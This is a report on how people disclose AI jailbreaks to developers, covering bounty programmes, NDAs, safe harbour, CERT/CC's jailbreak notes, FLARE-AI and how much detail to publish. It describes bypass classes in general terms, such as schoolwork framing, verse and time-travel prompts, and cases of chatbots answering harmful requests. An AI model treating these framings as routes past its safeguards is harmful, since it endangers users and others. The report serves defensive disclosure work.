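| SpaceXAI email | "Model issues" | Anyone | None offered | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

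Someone who emails a jailbreak to Anthropic may well get a reply within three business days, but can't count on it because the company's rules are unclear. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within that time. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models and "content issues", but also invites people to email jailbreaks with enough detail for staff to repeat them.

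OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy for numbering vulnerabilities and refers finders to "dedicated channels" instead. Its older rules on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd directed finders to a separate form.

Meta excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Piao and colleagues count Microsoft among the companies that actively support AI reports, because it publishes a severity table for AI flaws and has revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor. They do not record whether Microsoft accepts jailbreaks, so a finder would have to ask.

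Google's feedback tools are poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A second form is for content that is illegal in the user's country, and Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method. If somebody reported the homework bypass this way, Google's staff would see one bad answer about dieting and might not realise that the homework framing had produced it.

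OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biology jailbreak is more than it pays for most software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical vulnerability in a core product can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. But most other jailbreaks earn nothing under OpenAI's public programmes, so people who want payment have a reason to look for software bugs instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Anthropic has warned that a finder without a well-paid legitimate channel could sell a jailbreak on a black market. That is a real concern for powerful jailbreaks, but hardly anyone would pay for a bypass that ordinary users stumble upon.

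### Whether an easy, narrow bypass qualifies

Anthropic treats biology and cybersecurity very differently. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the latest model with its classifiers. They earn the reward by finding one technique that gets detailed answers across a wide range of requests. Anthropic decides which findings qualify and pays on a sliding scale.

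Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing an NDA. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but finders can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

A bypass that unlocks only one answer is too narrow to qualify for the biology programme, even if that answer is dangerous. An ordinary phrase that unlocked the whole set of questions could earn the full reward, however easy it was to find, provided it was new. Anthropic also says the programme should give people a legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but those reports would probably earn nothing because the programme pays only for new ones.

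OpenAI's biology programme has a similar standard. For GPT-5.5, a single prompt had to get the model to answer five questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, OpenAI doubled the reward and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). It may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, so a bypass that worked on only one or two questions could earn something.

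The cyber programme accepts reports of easy and narrow bypasses. If it had existed at the time, researchers could have used it to report the phrase "fix this code", for example. Anthropic's assessment was that the phrase gave attackers nothing new, so the report would have received the lowest rating, "Informational". But according to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum stresses that a zero on its similar scale means a company's usual policies and security practices should be enough to deal with a jailbreak, not that the company should ignore it.

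The homework bypass qualifies for none of these programmes. OpenAI's public safety bounty makes exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Dangerous dieting advice might meet the first condition, but it is hard to see a discrete remedy for it. The finder can report it only through OpenAI's form or Anthropic's email address.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that external pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is so much more open about cybersecurity than about biology. The timing fits, because the company launched the cyber programme after the Fable 5 suspension. But Anthropic also has a better reason for secrecy in biology, where a single good answer could do lasting damage. That is a reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a finder may not say, in general terms, that a repaired flaw existed.

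### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

The most common explanation, given in OpenAI's older rules on Bugcrowd, is that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that solving them often takes substantial research. Google has similarly argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google adds in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be impossible.

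Piao and colleagues give a comparison that supports the companies. A spell-checker will correct the grammar of an abusive letter, but nobody could claim a bug bounty for that. On this view, people now expect software to prevent harm, but a security team is the wrong place to report every case where it doesn't. The comparison works for rude poems but less well for weapons, because a spell-checker corrects the wording of what the user already knows, whereas a chatbot may supply knowledge the user lacks.

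Google's point about the user's own session makes sense for stolen accounts, where one customer can harm another. It makes less sense for an attacker who wants help with a bomb, because he can get that help within his own session.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that repairs need long-term work, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their view, as does FAR.AI's finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had blocked publicly known techniques that still worked on Google's model. Google is right that no company can promise to stop every bypass, which is a reason to be modest about repairs. But a company can collect reports without promising to repair everything, and it would at least learn which bypasses people find.

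OpenAI now pays for some jailbreaks itself, which also weakens the claim that they don't suit bug bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic have made these bounties workable by setting a fixed list of questions and a clear standard of success. General complaints that a chatbot said something harmful have neither, so companies would have to judge thousands of them one by one. Piao and colleagues found that vendors were struggling to encourage AI reports without attracting many that were irrelevant to security. For easy bypasses, the volume of reports is probably a better reason for caution than the difficulty of a fix.

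### Before signing an NDA

Finders must sign an NDA to join either biology programme. Anthropic's covers all jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", unless the company agrees to their release. It also covers the questions, the details of the safeguards and the names of other participants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, whose NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic itself may store, share and publish whatever participants submit indefinitely.

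There are good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic gives participants a set of dangerous questions and information about its defences, which it could hardly do if they were free to post this material. A finder might also publish a jailbreak before the repair is ready. Even after the repair, the jailbreak can work again if someone changes a few words, as Shen and colleagues found with ChatGPT, so the original prompt may remain useful to attackers for a long time.

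The objection to these NDAs is that they cover much more than the dangerous details and have no end date. The public can't learn how often the safeguards fail or how long repairs take. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. When OpenAI opened the GPT-5.5 programme, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their report. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid.

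An NDA also achieves less when the bypass is easy to find, because it binds only the person who signed it. If ten other people find the same wording, they can still post it whenever they like, and the NDA mainly prevents the most cooperative finder from discussing it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. These would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret permanently but let finders describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers. For biology, this seems better than either full secrecy or no NDA, because it protects the only material an attacker could use.

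Under the current terms, someone who has a universal biology jailbreak and cares mostly about getting it fixed and getting paid may reasonably sign the NDA. A researcher who needs to publish probably shouldn't, at least without written permission to describe the result. Anyone who has a jailbreak before applying should ask whether the NDA would cover it. If the jailbreak is urgent, emailing the company immediately is better than waiting for an application to go through.

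### What safe harbour covers

A safe harbour protects a finder from legal action by the company, but only if the finder follows its terms. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy in good faith, but it alone decides whether the research did so. Anthropic makes a similar promise in the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty, which also exclude jailbreaks.

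It is therefore unclear whether the promise protects someone who tested Claude for jailbreaks and emailed the results. Anthropic asked for such reports, so a lawsuit seems unlikely. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to produce harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and a promise not to sue does not stop a company from closing an account. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's programmes, has a separate field for an AI safe harbour. That field was blank in the entry for the Anthropic disclosure programme that has since closed.

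Clearer wording would solve much of this. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call on developers to protect good-faith research. They provide legal language that companies can adopt, a checklist for outside researchers, and a standard form for reporting flaws.

Until companies adopt such terms, every additional test may break the rules again, yet the developer needs to know how often a bypass works and on what kinds of requests. Anthropic's policy limits researchers to what is necessary to prove that a flaw exists. Someone who stumbled on the homework bypass could repeat the original request a few times, note the results and stop. Anthropic also gives an address for questions about whether planned research fits its rules, and writing to it is sensible before testing anything more dangerous.

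### What developers do with a report

A developer normally starts by trying to reproduce the bypass, which may take several attempts. OpenAI sets a minimum success rate for some other attacks. For example, it accepts a report that hidden text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

That rule is sensible for hijacking, where an attacker may get only one chance at each victim, but it would be a bad rule for jailbreaks, where the attacker can keep trying. A finder should therefore report the success rate even if it is low, and the developer shouldn't dismiss a jailbreak just because the first attempt failed.

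If the bypass works, the developer rates its severity. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have published scales for cyber jailbreaks, but participants in the biology programmes can't see how the companies grade their reports. This makes a rejection hard to challenge, because the finder doesn't know whether the company considered the answer harmless, inaccurate or too narrow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and to let an independent expert hear appeals.

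The developer may then block the technique with a classifier or train the model to refuse it. A crude filter for the homework bypass could also block pupils who want help with nutrition lessons, so the developer might wait and train the next model to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Companies can also decline to act. Piao and colleagues found that the reasons for excluding AI flaws in general included that the model was behaving as expected, that the finder had shown no real security impact, and that the result wasn't reproducible. GitHub accepts some low risks to make its product more usable. Declining may be right when a fix would do more harm than the bypass, but explaining why would help the finder decide what to do next.

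Some finders get no reply beyond an automated one. SpaceXAI's bounty programme excludes "model issues" and directs people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper says he wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he got only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, and one case isn't enough to judge how it treats other reports. But he had no way of knowing whether anyone had read his email, and a finder in that position may well conclude that publishing is the only way to get a response.

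Contacts inside a company help less than one might expect. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to make repairs and don't promise to act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have also had to approach people they knew personally to draw attention to a finding, and most users don't know anyone to approach.

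### When many people report the same bypass

Many people may report an easy bypass at once, which rarely happens with a difficult one. Suppose 200 users send in the homework bypass and a reviewer needs half an hour to check each report. Checking them all would take 100 hours for one flaw. If the company checks the first report fully and spends five minutes matching each of the others to it, the total falls to about 17 hours. It still has to read every report, since one might describe a more dangerous version.

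Software companies usually pay only for the first report of a flaw. Anthropic does this in its public bug bounty, and it pays a single reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It is also working on a broad repair for ways round the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. Meanwhile, it still accepts reports about them but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates.

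Duplicate reports are harder to identify with jailbreaks. Two prompts that look quite different may exploit the same weakness, while two that differ by a few words may need separate repairs. If a company paid for each wording, one person could turn a single idea into twenty claims. If it paid only for the first report, a second finder would get nothing for staying quiet and might prefer the attention that a public post brings. A company could reduce that temptation with little effort by telling later finders that it already has the report, when it expects a repair and whether it will credit them.

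Duplicate reports also help the company judge how easily an attacker could discover a technique. The severity scales include this factor, and an assessor would otherwise have to guess it. If 200 people independently report the same bypass within a month, the company has good evidence that it is easy to find. It should therefore count duplicates before closing them.

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, which advises on programmes that receive reports of bypassed safeguards, whether or not they pay for them. According to Professional Security, the two bodies started from the NCSC's existing guidance on software vulnerabilities and drew on the Institute's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. They warned that a company without the right processes might mishandle the reports it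 receives.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the two bodies thought the new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help. The warning about capacity still matters, because a company that opens an inbox without hiring anyone to read it may leave people worse off: finders would believe they had done their part and stay quiet while the bypass remained open. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, advises organisations to decide how they will handle AI reports before the number of reports forces them to. For easy bypasses, a modest start would be a form that records the method, sends an automatic case number and groups similar reports for a person to review.

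### Sending the report and keeping a record

Finding the right address can take some care, even at a company that wants reports. Anthropic's 2025 policy and its 2026 bug bounty rules give different email addresses for jailbreaks, and its older disclosure programme on HackerOne no longer takes submissions. The 2026 address is the safer choice, and a finder can copy in the 2025 one.

The report should include the exact wording, the product and model, the date and time, and how many attempts succeeded. It should also include what harm could follow and whether other models gave the same answer. For the homework bypass, a useful summary would be that the chatbot gave unsafe dieting advice in four of five attempts when the request sounded like schoolwork, and refused all five direct requests. The developer can read this in a minute and check it the same day.

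Anthropic asks finders to mention any plans to publish, but insists that they attach no demands or threats. A finder could write "I plan to publish a general description on 1 March and am happy to discuss the date", which only states an intention. Writing "Pay me or I will publish on 1 March" would lose them the protection of the safe harbour. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written agreement before revealing even that a flaw exists, so a finder who never gets an answer can't publish without going against that request.

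The finder should keep a dated record containing the original conversation, a copy of the report, any automatic reply and a note of each later message. This record may be the only evidence left once the company changes the model. If the model's answer contains dangerous instructions, the finder should store it securely or keep a redacted version, and shouldn't put it in a shared folder. If a week or two passes without a reply, the finder can send the same dated report to a second address or to a member of the company's safety team.

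## When one bypass works on several companies' models

The homework bypass that gets dangerous dieting advice from one company's chatbot may also work on a rival's. If the finder reports it to the first company, only that company's chatbot gets fixed. Finders have no settled way to tell every affected developer at once. But CERT/CC, which has passed reports of software flaws to vendors since 1988, published two notes on jailbreaks in 2025. Researchers have since built a form that sends one report to many recipients.

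### Why easy bypasses carry over

Companies train chat models on broadly similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so their models tend to share weaknesses. O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, describes a weakness that Princeton engineers found across AI chatbots. A lead researcher called the chatbots' safety mechanisms "very fragile". CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports one bypass that worked on eight services and another that worked on seven, each with almost identical wording across services.

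An easy bypass is especially likely to work on other companies' models because nobody tailored it to one. For example, any chatbot that helps pupils can understand a request that sounds like homework. The student's string of forty words is less likely to work on other chatbots because a program found it by searching for weaknesses in one, though researchers have found strings of this kind that do.

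Two products may also share a bypass because they run on the same model. As Longpre and Appel point out, companies often build a model into their products without the public knowing, so a finder can't list everyone affected.

Still, the finder has to test the other models, since FAR.AI's leaderboard showed that techniques that break one company's model can fail on another's.

### When only one developer hears of it

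Suppose the finder tells company A, which fixes its chatbot within a week, but company B's chatbot still gives the advice. Anyone who was misusing A's chatbot will notice the refusals and may move to B's.

Outsiders learn little from a quiet repair, because only people who already use the bypass are likely to notice the change. Publication is more dangerous. If the finder announces that A has fixed a bypass involving homework, readers can try the idea on every other chatbot the same day. The finder may have followed coordinated disclosure exactly and still have given B no warning.

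It would help if the first company to receive a report passed it on, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The finder therefore has to write to each company. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned several developers about a universal jailbreak and called the responses "underwhelming", according to Futurism. Some companies did not reply, and others claimed that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes.

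### Testing each model

A report to several companies needs comparable results for each model, and a model's name doesn't identify exactly what the finder tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. The finder should therefore record the exact version, how they reached it, any settings, the date, and the country, because local laws differ.

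Each try should start in a fresh chat, so that an earlier answer can't influence a later one. The finder should decide beforehand what counts as a success and should also make the request directly, without the homework wording. Suppose 20 tries of each kind on two models give these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the direct request | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Answered the homework wording | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
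| Plausible success rate for the homework wording | 36% to 81% | 0.1% to 25% |

The last row gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates that fit the counts reasonably well. The bypass clearly works on model A, though its true success rate could be well below or above 60%. Model A is also more vulnerable than model B. If the two were equally vulnerable, 13 successes would split this unevenly by chance only about once in 2,300 comparisons.

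The result for model B is harder to interpret. It answered the direct request just as often, so there is no sign that the homework wording helped. But the single success doesn't show that B is safe, because an attacker can keep trying. If the tries are independent and the success rate is 5%, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 tries. At 25%, three tries are enough, while at 0.1% it takes almost 700. Twenty tries are too few to distinguish these rates. The finder should therefore also send the counts to B's developer and leave further testing to them.

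A model that refuses all 20 times might still comply with up to about 14% of attempts, since a model with that rate would refuse 20 times in a row about one time in 20. Twenty tries are therefore too few for a finder to tell a company that its model is unaffected.

The counts also can't show whether the advice is accurate, how dangerous it is, whether another wording would work better or whether the result will hold after the next update. Longpre and Appel ask for figures on how often a flaw appears "for relevant prompts", which calls for testing several wordings, because twenty tries of one sentence measure only how often that sentence works.

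This testing takes 80 requests, many of which may break the companies' usage policies. Someone with an ordinary account could instead try the bypass five times on each model. If three of the five tries succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, but the developer still learns that the bypass works and can measure the rate properly.

### One date for everyone

Once the results are ready, the finder should write to all affected developers on the same day. Each developer needs the bypass's wording, the results for its own model and a list of the other companies that the finder has notified. With the list, the companies' security teams can talk to each other, and each company can see that an early announcement could expose the rest.

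Everyone involved needs to agree on a single embargo. Suppose company A can repair its model in a week, B needs a month and C never replies. If A announces its repair as soon as it is ready, B's model stays exposed for another three weeks. If everyone waits for C, nobody ever publishes. A fixed date avoids both problems, as long as a company can get an extension only by showing what it has done so far.

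The publication date for an easy bypass should be fairly early, because other people may soon find it, but it has to leave the slower companies some time to fix their models.

Shortly before the date, the finder should repeat the tests on the current versions, adding a few wordings that the developers haven't seen. If A's model now answers 2 of 20 requests instead of 12, the repair has helped but hasn't closed the bypass. The finder can then publish the results with the date and version of each test.

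### CERT/CC's two jailbreak notes

A finder can hand much of this work to a coordinator. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) concerns only one company, but it shows how a coordinator can help a finder who has made no progress alone.

David Kuszmar, an AI researcher, discovered the bypass in November 2024. heise online's *ChatGPT*, citing BleepingComputer, says he contacted OpenAI soon afterwards. The company referred him to the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, where its programme excluded jailbreaks. He also contacted several US authorities, including the FBI, but they showed no interest. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, he then used CERT/CC's online reporting system.

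CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. That is its usual deadline for disclosing software flaws. Its staff had reproduced the bypass several times. ChatGPT removed their request as a violation of its rules, then answered it anyway.

An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Kuszmar and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, but SC Media reports that BleepingComputer could still use the bypass on the morning of publication. Both accounts may be right, since a mitigation can make a bypass less reliable without stopping it. Kuszmar had failed to get OpenAI's attention himself, but CERT/CC got him a public answer.

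The second case, from April 2025, is the one that involved eight services. Kuszmar reported one bypass and Jacob Liddle the other. CERT/CC considered both to be of low severity by themselves but thought that their effect on so many services increased the risk. It published on 25 April, and its note records the following contacts:

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement shown |
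|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | No |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | Not known | No |

X had about a third as much time as most of the others. The note doesn't explain the delay, but it shows that even an experienced coordinator may not reach every company on the same day. A minimum of, say, 30 days for every company would have moved publication to 8 May.

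DeepSeek took three weeks to answer. It called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and promised to keep improving its safeguards. It also said its model had hallucinated the internal settings it appeared to reveal. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the affected services but marks it "Not Affected" by the first bypass, presumably because DeepSeek denied that any real information had leaked.

CERT/CC writes that various vendors sent statements and changed their services, but the note shows only DeepSeek's statement. A missing statement doesn't prove that a company ignored the report, because OpenAI's entry in the January note has none either, even though the text above it quotes one. Neither note gives the date of a fix or success rates before and after, so an outsider can't tell how quickly the companies acted or how well the changes worked.

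This is partly because of the format. In the machine-readable version of the January note, CERT/CC warns that its notes mainly identify vendors, not specific products. That works for a browser maker that can publish its own list of affected versions, but it is less useful for a chatbot whose users often can't see which version they are using.

### A standard report and FLARE-AI

In 2025, more than 30 researchers proposed a scheme to fill such gaps. Longpre and Appel describe a standard report that covers the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Tags help the developer decide how urgent the report is. The researchers also want developers to offer a safe harbour, accept anonymous reports and pay for reports of a wider range of flaws.

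A new Disclosure Coordination Center would route the reports. It could notify the model's developer and the companies that host the model, build apps on it or supplied its data. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the publication date and handle requests for more time. The date and any extensions are much of what a finder otherwise has to negotiate with each company.

In 2026 some of the same researchers turned the idea into FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. They had surveyed 12 existing systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and only two, those of CERT/CC and Google, asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. A developer needs to know this to decide how fast to work.

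The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the finder gets guidance on whom to contact and the form ends there, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Otherwise, the form shows only questions relevant to the earlier answers. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

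The finder names the affected models, and the software suggests the matching developers, coordinators and incident databases. It then sends the report to the ones the finder chooses, by email or directly into their systems, in a format that computers can sort. The finder can also download the report without sending it to anyone. For the homework bypass, the finder can reach five companies and CERT/CC by filling in one form.

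Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. This is good evidence that the form is usable. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports, faster handling or better coordination.

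Nine of the 49 experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and several of the organisations that helped design FLARE-AI have committed to connecting their own systems to it. But a company that receives a standard report doesn't have to answer it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to engage. FLARE-AI saves the finder a lot of typing, but its link to CERT/CC matters because someone still has to press slow companies for a fix.

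### What developers already tell each other

Large developers can also tell each other about jailbreaks privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the later jailbreak scale, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary.

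The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found little sharing, but they examined reporting systems from the outside and could easily have missed a confidential exchange. The Forum's account is believable, though it doesn't show how often an outsider's report reaches a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the Forum's channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

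The Forum's membership is a more obvious limit. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June, its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the eight services in CERT/CC's April note (DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral AI) belonged to companies outside that group. An exchange among members would not have reached those companies, including DeepSeek, the only company whose answer to CERT/CC is public.

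### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year round, check submitters' identities and grade every jailbreak by the same public standard. Outside specialists would judge the dangerous answers. The clearinghouse would then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

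During the embargo, the clearinghouse could help the companies share repairs, for instance by hosting examples they could all use to train their classifiers. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit and would pay them a bounty from a fund financed by the companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

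CERT/CC already receives reports, contacts several vendors and publishes on a deadline. A new organisation would add grading, bounties and statistics. For an easy bypass, the statistics may be the most useful, because they would show which companies leave well-known techniques working. Bounties matter less, since most people who stumble on such a bypass put little work into finding it. It might therefore be quicker to give CERT/CC the staff and data for these tasks than to set up a new organisation that companies have no reason to trust yet.

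### Leaks, volume and liability

A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and FLARE-AI reduces it by keeping no central copy, but each recipient still has a copy of the report. If, for illustration, each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a report before the flaw is fixed, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% with eight recipients and 33% with 40.

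Leaking a single easy bypass may do little harm because attackers could have found the wording themselves. A collection would be more useful to them, since it would show which wording works on which model. It is probably safest to send the working prompt only to the affected developers and the coordinator, and a general description to everyone else. A clearinghouse that hosts training examples would need much stronger security than a reporting form, and it should delete material that the companies no longer use.

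The number of reports is also a worry, especially if ordinary users can submit them. If 200 people who find the homework bypass each write to five companies, the companies spend more than 80 hours sorting 1,000 messages at five minutes each. A shared centre would receive only 200 messages, which it could sort in about 17 hours and summarise once for every company, but it would have to pay for that work.

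Checking submitters' identities, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, would keep out some spam but also discourage a teenager who found a bypass while doing homework. A reasonable compromise would be to accept low-risk reports through a short anonymous form and require identity checks for dangerous ones.

Companies may also avoid acknowledging reports because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that it ignores reports for this reason.

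A coordinator gives companies less reason to stay silent. CERT/CC's notes give the date on which it notified each company listed, so there is a record that a company knew even if it doesn't reply. But companies could become more reluctant to share details with each other. In a brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage such sharing. A sensible protection would cover sharing a report without excusing a company that received one and did nothing.

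### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models fit badly into any shared embargo, because one that lasted until every downloaded copy was safe would never end.

The coordinator can still notify companies that run the model for their own customers. A tutoring service, for example, could filter dieting questions or switch to a newer version within days. This makes Longpre and Appel's plan to route reports to hosting services and app developers particularly useful. The embargo should be long enough for those companies and the developers of hosted models to act, but its length shouldn't depend on private copies that nobody can repair.

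## How much to publish, and when

A finder who decides to publish must also decide how much detail to include. In an article about the homework bypass, the finder could say only that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous dieting advice, or could include the exact request and the answer. The finder can also release some details now and others after a repair.

### Six levels of detail

The developer should get everything in the private report, so the table shows what everyone else gets at each level. "Defenders" here means other developers' safety teams and companies that build products on the model.

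| What the finder prints | Defenders | Researchers who want to replicate | The public | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A reason to check their products | Almost nothing | A warning | A reason to start looking |
| Its general class | An idea of what to filter | A starting point | A sense of how easy it is | Often the whole method, if the bypass is easy |
| Success rates by model | Which model to fix or avoid | A result to compare with | Evidence about each company | Which model to try first |
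| A redacted template | Enough structure for a more precise filter | Most of the method | Little more | Most of the method |
| The working prompt | A ready-made test | An exact repeat, until the model changes | Proof that anyone could do it | A method that takes no thought |
| The harmful output | Very little | A way to check the grading | Proof of how serious it is | The dangerous information itself |

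The rows are not in strict order of danger. The harmful output can be the most dangerous item in the table, even though it reveals nothing about the bypass. Success rates can reveal which model is weakest, and if everyone already knows the technique, that may be the only new thing an attacker learns.

Details also help attackers more in combination. If a report says only that some chatbots give unsafe advice when a request sounds like schoolwork, an attacker knows the class of jailbreak but still has to try several chatbots. If it adds that model A complies 12 times in 20 and model B only once, the attacker can go straight to model A. If the finder wants to warn model A's customers before the repair, it is better to name the model and the kind of harm and leave out the class of jailbreak.

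### When the name gives the method away

For some easy bypasses, naming the type of attack reveals almost as much as printing the prompt. In the Italian study of verse, for example, poetry got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, and anyone who reads that knows what to try next. The Indian Express printed a line from one of the poems, but a reader who understands the idea can write another. Bisconti's remark that nearly any change of style would work gave attackers more ideas, but developers could also learn from it that a filter for poems would be too narrow.

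Suppose the exact wording of the homework bypass works 60% of the time, and wording that a reader makes up from the general description works 30%. If the tries are independent, the reader needs about 1.7 tries on average with the exact wording and about 3.3 without it, so redacting the prompt delays an attacker by perhaps a minute. But someone who reads that "a string of forty unrelated words" defeats the bookshop chatbot would still have to search for the string, which took the student three weeks.

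Before publishing, a finder can test whether the draft reveals the bypass even with the prompt redacted. A colleague who has never seen the prompt reads the draft and tries to get past the safeguard, preferably with one of the milder requests that the model refuses. If the colleague succeeds within five minutes, the finder has to decide whether to name the class of jailbreak at all. Redacting the prompt is still worthwhile, because it stops people who would paste a prompt but wouldn't bother to write one.

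Withholding the harmful output makes sense even when everything else is public. Readers can save a published answer and use it without the chatbot, even after the bypass is fixed. If the answer is wrong, as with the dieting advice, it can also hurt anyone who follows it. To show that the failure is serious, the finder can ask a specialist to read the output and describe in general terms how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. Outsiders then have to trust the specialist, but that is a minor drawback when the output is dangerous.

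### What research papers do

Researchers who study attacks on language models usually publish them, but often don't say whether they warned anyone first. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024, mentioned contacting a vendor. They found the papers by searching the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, for "security" together with terms for common types of attack, such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They read the sections of each paper most likely to mention contact with a vendor, then searched the text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

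None of the 80 papers declared a coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. The lack of declared disclosures probably makes researchers look more careless than they were. Many of them attacked models they had trained themselves or old ones such as Google's BERT, and some papers were mainly about defences. Others may have written to a company without mentioning it. "Jailbreak" was not among the search terms, so the result is better evidence about the field's habits than about jailbreak papers. Some jailbreak researchers have notified the affected companies, including Shen and colleagues, and Polyakov and Kuznetsov, who did so before publishing their GPT-5.4 jailbreak.

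Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, they recommend making a best effort to alert the provider or the platform that hosts the model. They cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and others as a good example because the researchers reported an attack to OpenAI and published after the company mitigated it.

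For an easy bypass, 60 to 90 days is a long time, because somebody else may find the same wording within a week. But the period need not delay a paper much if researchers notify the developer as soon as they confirm the result, since writing and peer review often take months anyway. Researchers who post their work online before review would have to hold it back, and a shorter period seems reasonable for them.

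Lent and colleagues also want researchers to release their attack code when that is appropriate. They found no usable code for 36% of the papers, and they argue that criminals will make time to rebuild an attack while busy defenders may not. This is a fair argument for complicated attacks. But defenders can write a test for an easy jailbreak from a one-sentence description, so printing the prompt saves them little work.

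### Withholding the prompts and telling nobody

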